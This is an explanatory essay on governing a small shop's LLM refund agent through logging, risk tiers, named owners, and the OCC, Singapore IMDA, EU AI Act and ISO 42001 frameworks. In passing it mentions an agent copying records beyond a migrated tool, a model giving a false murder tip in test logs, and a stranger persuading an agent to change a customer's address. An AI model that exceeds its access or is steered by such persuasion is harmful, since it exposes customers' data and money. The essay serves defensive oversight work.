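An attacker may want a complete agent log more than the original data. The Cursor breach began with stored records of coding agents' sessions. A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to get into other systems. Warp, another maker of coding tools, had agent logs exposed through one of its suppliers in October. Its chief executive estimated that about 1% of users might be affected (Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026)). That would be about 8,000 people if the figure of 800,000 users on Warp's website is current.

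Deleting logs early would reduce this problem but make late discoveries impossible. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it wouldn't have found the false murder tip. The shop could keep full contexts for 90 days, and after that only the tool requests, amounts and version numbers, without names or email text. It should remove passwords and card numbers before logging anything, and let very few people open the log.

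Logs also monitor customers and employees. Customers may expect the shop to read a complaint, but not to run it through a second model, perhaps from another company. The approval records show how long each employee spent on each request, and a manager could easily use them to rank employees by speed. The shop should tell customers and employees what it records, and use approval times to find badly designed screens and excessive workloads, not to judge individual employees.

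## Matching controls to uses and assigning responsibility

The shop can't afford to keep full logs, staff an approval queue and test every release for every LLM use, and most uses don't need all three. A tool that suggests subject lines for the newsletter can do little harm if an employee picks the line, whereas an agent that pays refunds can lose money overnight when no one is watching. The shop has to know which LLM tools and agents it is running before it can decide which controls each one needs.

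### Listing the uses and naming an owner

The inventory should have one entry for each use, not for each product. The shop may rent one model to write product descriptions and answer refund emails, but these uses involve different data, tools and possible harm.

Asking each team will reveal most uses. Card statements show subscriptions that nobody mentioned, and the API keys on the shop's model provider account show programs that somebody wrote and forgot. Suppliers also add AI features to software the shop already has, so contract renewals are a good time to ask about them. The list of uses protects the shop only if somebody acts on it. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a safer platform when an agent copied records from a tool it hadn't moved.

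Each entry needs an owner. The American Banker piece on the revised model-risk guidance asks whether a bank could immediately name the person, rather than the committee or function, accountable for every agent in its critical processes. At the shop, this person might be Emma, the customer service manager. She needs the authority to pause the agent and lower its limits, and a deputy for when she is on holiday. She shouldn't also approve its releases, because she wants complaints resolved the same day. The person who does the accounts would be a better approver.

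### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, introduced the most detailed official scheme for sorting uses of this kind. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems such as a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

The OCC's supervisory framework guides bank examiners and sets no requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left, because the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to conventional models. It groups sixteen components under six pillars, and two of the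 components appear twice.

| Pillar | Components | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | It may refund orders but not give safety advice |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The shop works out the most it could lose in a weekend |
| Control | Approval or supervision by people; cybersecurity; privacy; legal compliance; management of data; management of model risk | Code holds refunds above £100 |
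| Oversight | Approval or supervision by people; accountability and governance; monitoring of performance; transparency and reporting | Emma owns the agent and sees its alerts |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can answer urgent emails if the agent stops |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Someone who didn't build the agent tries to make it fail |

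For the first pillar, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may write down before it deploys a system: what the system is and isn't designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it may take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

The shop could fit this into one paragraph: "The agent answers emails about refunds on website orders. It may read the sender's own orders and the returns policy, refund up to £100 per order to the original card, and reply to the address on the order. It passes everything else to staff." Each permission should match a limit in the code. The original lookup tool was supposed to return only the sender's own orders, but it returned anyone's.

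### Choosing a risk tier

A risk tier is a class that an organisation assigns to a use according to the harm its failure could do, and it determines the controls. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may base the tier on the possible consequences, how much agency the system takes over from people, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication is not the basis. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

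The framework includes illustrative tiers, but a company outside banking can draw its own lines. Morrison Foerster's summary lists nine factors that may matter:

- how much depends on the decision
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers and on money
- autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether people can explain the output
- where the system and its data came from
- the scope of its permissions
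- which other systems depend on it

It is better to let the worst consequence set a minimum tier and use the other factors only to raise it. Averaging the scores can hide a severe risk. If the shop rates each of the nine factors from 1 to 5, a use that scores 5 for irreversible harm and 1 for everything else averages about 1.4, which looks safe.

Counting human oversight as a factor in choosing a tier also makes the reasoning circular. If an employee approves every refund, the shop may put the agent in a lower tier, which may then require less approval. To avoid this, the shop can first choose a tier as if there were no human oversight, then choose the controls, and then judge how much risk remains. In that last step, it should assume that approval reduces risk only modestly, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

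### Three versions of the refund agent

Suppose the shop considers three versions. One drafts replies for an employee to send. The second sends replies itself and pays refunds of up to £100, and the third can also change customers' accounts. All three could run on the same model, but they belong in different tiers.

| | Low tier: drafts replies | Middle tier: pays small refunds | High tier: changes accounts |
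|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | An employee sends a false draft | Wrong refunds up to the £2,500 daily cap | A stranger takes over an account |
| Access | Reads the sender's orders and the policies | Adds refunds to the original card, with limits per order and per day | Adds a separate tool for each detail it may change |
| Approval | An employee sends every reply | An employee approves totals above £100 and any second refund | The customer confirms through the old address, and staff handle disputed cases |
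| Monitoring | Monthly sample of replies | Full log, alerts, and a check of every order with two refunds | The same, plus an alert when an order follows an account change |
| Release | The owner tests it on past emails | An independent reviewer must agree | An independent reviewer and the shop's director must agree, after a security test |
| Stopping | The owner can switch it off in working hours | Somebody can stop it at any hour | The same, and staff can freeze parcels going to changed addresses |
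| Scheduled review | Yearly | Every six months | Every three months |

The drafting version belongs in the low tier only while employees read the drafts. If they send nearly all of them unchanged after a few seconds, the agent is writing to customers almost by itself. The shop can check whether employees are reading the drafts by planting a few wrong ones that the code will never send.

The third version's new tool, which changes a customer's email address, weakens controls that worked well for the old tools, even though the change itself costs the shop nothing. The redesigned refund agent identifies customers by email address and replies only to the address on file. If a stranger persuades the agent to change that address, he passes both checks from then on. He can't redirect a refund, which still goes to the original card, but he can read the customer's orders and perhaps send her £240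 mixer to his own house. The shop therefore has to reassess the whole agent, not just the new tool.

In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), lawyer Alexander Boyd urges banks to document what each tool is allowed to do, what customer data it can access and who can shut it down, particularly where agents can change account records or carry out transactions.

### When to reassess

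Before a version goes live, its approver should sign a short record of its tests, known faults and tier. The record covers only that version. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess a use after any material change, and may revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

It is hard to decide which changes are material, because the size of an edit is a poor guide. The manager's six-word line about resolving complaints the same day cost the shop £240. A workable rule is to run a fixed set of saved cases, including the broken mixer, after every change to the instructions. A new model, tool, data source or group of users, or a higher limit, should also trigger a new choice of tier.

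A new way to reach an old system should count as well, such as the "Edit Image" button that X added to users' pictures.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance is written from the perspective of the deploying organisation rather than an examiner. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed it, and the digital development minister launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or buys agents. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes four dimensions.

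1. Assess and bound the risks before deployment. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, explains that this means choosing suitable uses, limiting access to tools and systems, and setting up identities and permissions for agents.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints where a person has to approve.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of approved services.
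4. Enable users to act responsibly. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should at least tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for.

The first dimension matters most for the shop, because it comes before the shop spends any money. If the shop decides not to build the version that changes accounts, it needs none of the controls in the last column of the table. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. None of the sixteen components in the OCC's framework is devoted to these risks, although interdependencies are one of its factors for choosing a tier. The OCC's framework gives suppliers and independent audit more prominence than IMDA's does, with a component for each.

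IMDA published version 1.5 of its agentic AI governance framework on 20 May. The update incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday, Google and others, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the case studies cover problems such as multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

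The case studies show how companies have put the guidance into practice, but they are much weaker evidence that it works. IMDA invited organisations to submit cases of responsible deployment, and a company whose agent had leaked customer data would be unlikely to volunteer. The named companies also have far more staff than a kitchen shop.

### Dividing responsibility between companies

The ministry says that humans are ultimately accountable for agents, but this doesn't establish which humans. Besides the provider and the deployer, there may be a vendor that builds the model into customer service software. The users are the employees who rely on that software and the customers who write to it.

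| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, model versions, its own storage of prompts | Keeping its promises about data, and giving notice before it retires a model |
| Vendor | The search, tools and logs in its software | Faults in that software, such as a search that ignores permissions |
| Deployer | Which uses to allow, the policies, limits and staffing | The result for the customer, and whether the whole arrangement is suitable |
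| Employee | Her own decisions, within the time and information she has | Following rules she knows and can realistically follow |

The last column omits customers because they have agreed to very little. A person who forges an email is responsible for the fraud, but an honest customer isn't responsible for checking what the agent tells her. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website.

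The shop's contract with its vendor mostly decides who bears the cost of a failure. Suppose the shop pays £6,000 a year for the software, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the vendor's search exposes customer records and the shop spends £40,000 dealing with it, the shop can recover at most £6,000. Its customers can still complain to the shop about the whole loss. A cap like this is a good reason to send the vendor less data.

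Before signing, the shop should ask which model the software uses, which other companies receive the prompts, and how much notice it will get of changes. It should also ask for an export of the logs and a way to turn the software off without calling the vendor, then test the software on its own past emails. A vendor that refuses a trial may still have a good product, but the shop would be relying entirely on the vendor's word.

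Bank regulators are asking about some of the same weaknesses. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Their sources also expect regulators to look more closely at banks' dependence on outside technology companies.

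### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike the two frameworks, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It can apply to a British shop if people in the EU use its agent's output, for example when the agent replies to customers in Ireland.

Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider of that system, even if another company supplies the model. The shop would probably be both provider and deployer of a refund agent it built itself. If it bought the agent from a vendor, it would usually be only the deployer.

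The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. From those dates, the deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
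- make sure that input data under its control is relevant and representative enough
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it appears dangerous
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell employees before using the system on them at work, and tell people when it helps to make certain decisions about them

Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

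Since 2 August 2026, a lighter duty has required providers of systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the shop built the agent, it should tell Irish customers in the agent's emails that they are dealing with AI.

Answering refund emails isn't on the list of high-risk uses, although the agent could pay out £5,000 over a weekend. The Act sorts systems mainly by the area of life they affect, whereas the OCC's approach gives more weight to what an agent can do unsupervised. The shop needs its own tiers because the legal category wouldn't cover the double refund. It also has to watch for new uses that count as high-risk. Evaluating employees is on the list, so using a model to rank staff by their approval records could make the shop subject to all these duties. Its plan to strip its logs after 90 days might then break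 the six-month rule.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A vendor may answer the shop's questions by sending a certificate that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. The standard requires a policy, defined responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. An organisation can hire an independent body to audit and certify it.

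A certificate is fair evidence that the vendor has these processes and that an outsider has examined them. It covers the management system, not the product, so it doesn't show how often the vendor's agent misquotes a returns policy. A company could assess the risk of double refunds, accept it, record the decision properly and keep its certificate. Certification doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act either.

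The shop should read the certificate's scope, since it may cover only one office or a product other than the one the shop is buying. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor uses and explains why it left others out. These documents take an hour to read and are more informative than the logo on the vendor's website, but the shop would learn more about the agent by testing it on 200 past emails.

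### Do frameworks change anything?

Examiners now routinely ask banks about AI, though Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they ask mainly to gather facts. Even a document without requirements seems to influence what banks prepare. The OCC said banks needn't assess themselves by its framework, but 13 days later Boyd was advising them on how to prepare for examinations under it.

This is evidence that frameworks change paperwork and perhaps budgets. There seems to be no study showing that companies that adopt one later have fewer data leaks or wrong payments. Such a study would be hard to do well, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework. Adopters may also report more incidents because they keep logs that reveal them. A fair comparison would need the number of tasks, a common definition of harm, and similar companies that adopted a framework at different times.

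Grok produced sexualised images after xAI had assessed that risk and rated it low, which gives some reason to doubt that risk assessments prevent failures. We can't tell from one case how many failures other assessments prevented, but this one suggests that an assessment is of little use if nobody updates it when the product changes.

A common complaint about the frameworks is that they are too vague to enforce. The OCC's text mostly describes what a bank "may" do and how controls "could" increase. The agency's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, prevents examiners from formally criticising a bank for not following guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make criticism even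 harder, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

Some vagueness is reasonable. A rule that held every refund above £100 would suit the kitchen shop but not a furniture retailer, and one that named particular techniques would soon be out of date. The regulators could still require results that don't depend on the technology, such as a named owner for every agent that moves money and a tested way to stop it. For now, the OCC's framework is useful to deployers, but the public can't rely on it for protection.

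Small firms have the opposite complaint. If the shop spent four hours documenting each of the sixteen components, it would use 64 hours, enough to read 1,920 replies at two minutes each. If all those replies were correct and the reader missed no errors, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.16% of replies were wrong. For a company with six employees, reading replies would probably be a better use of the time.

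Regulators have tried to allow for this. The OCC tells examiners to adjust their work to each community bank's size and complexity. Small US banks often answer to state agencies, which supervise about 79% of the country's banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers. The EU's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. For most breaches of deployers' duties, a large company faces up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a small one faces whichever is lower. With a turnover of €2 million, the shop's maximum would be €60,000.

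A small business can harm a customer as badly as a large one can. A woman hiding from a violent former partner is in the same danger whether a bank or a kitchen shop reveals her address. The shop can reasonably skip the committees and the certificate, but for each use it still needs a page naming the owner, the permitted actions, the tier, the last test and the person to call outside business hours.
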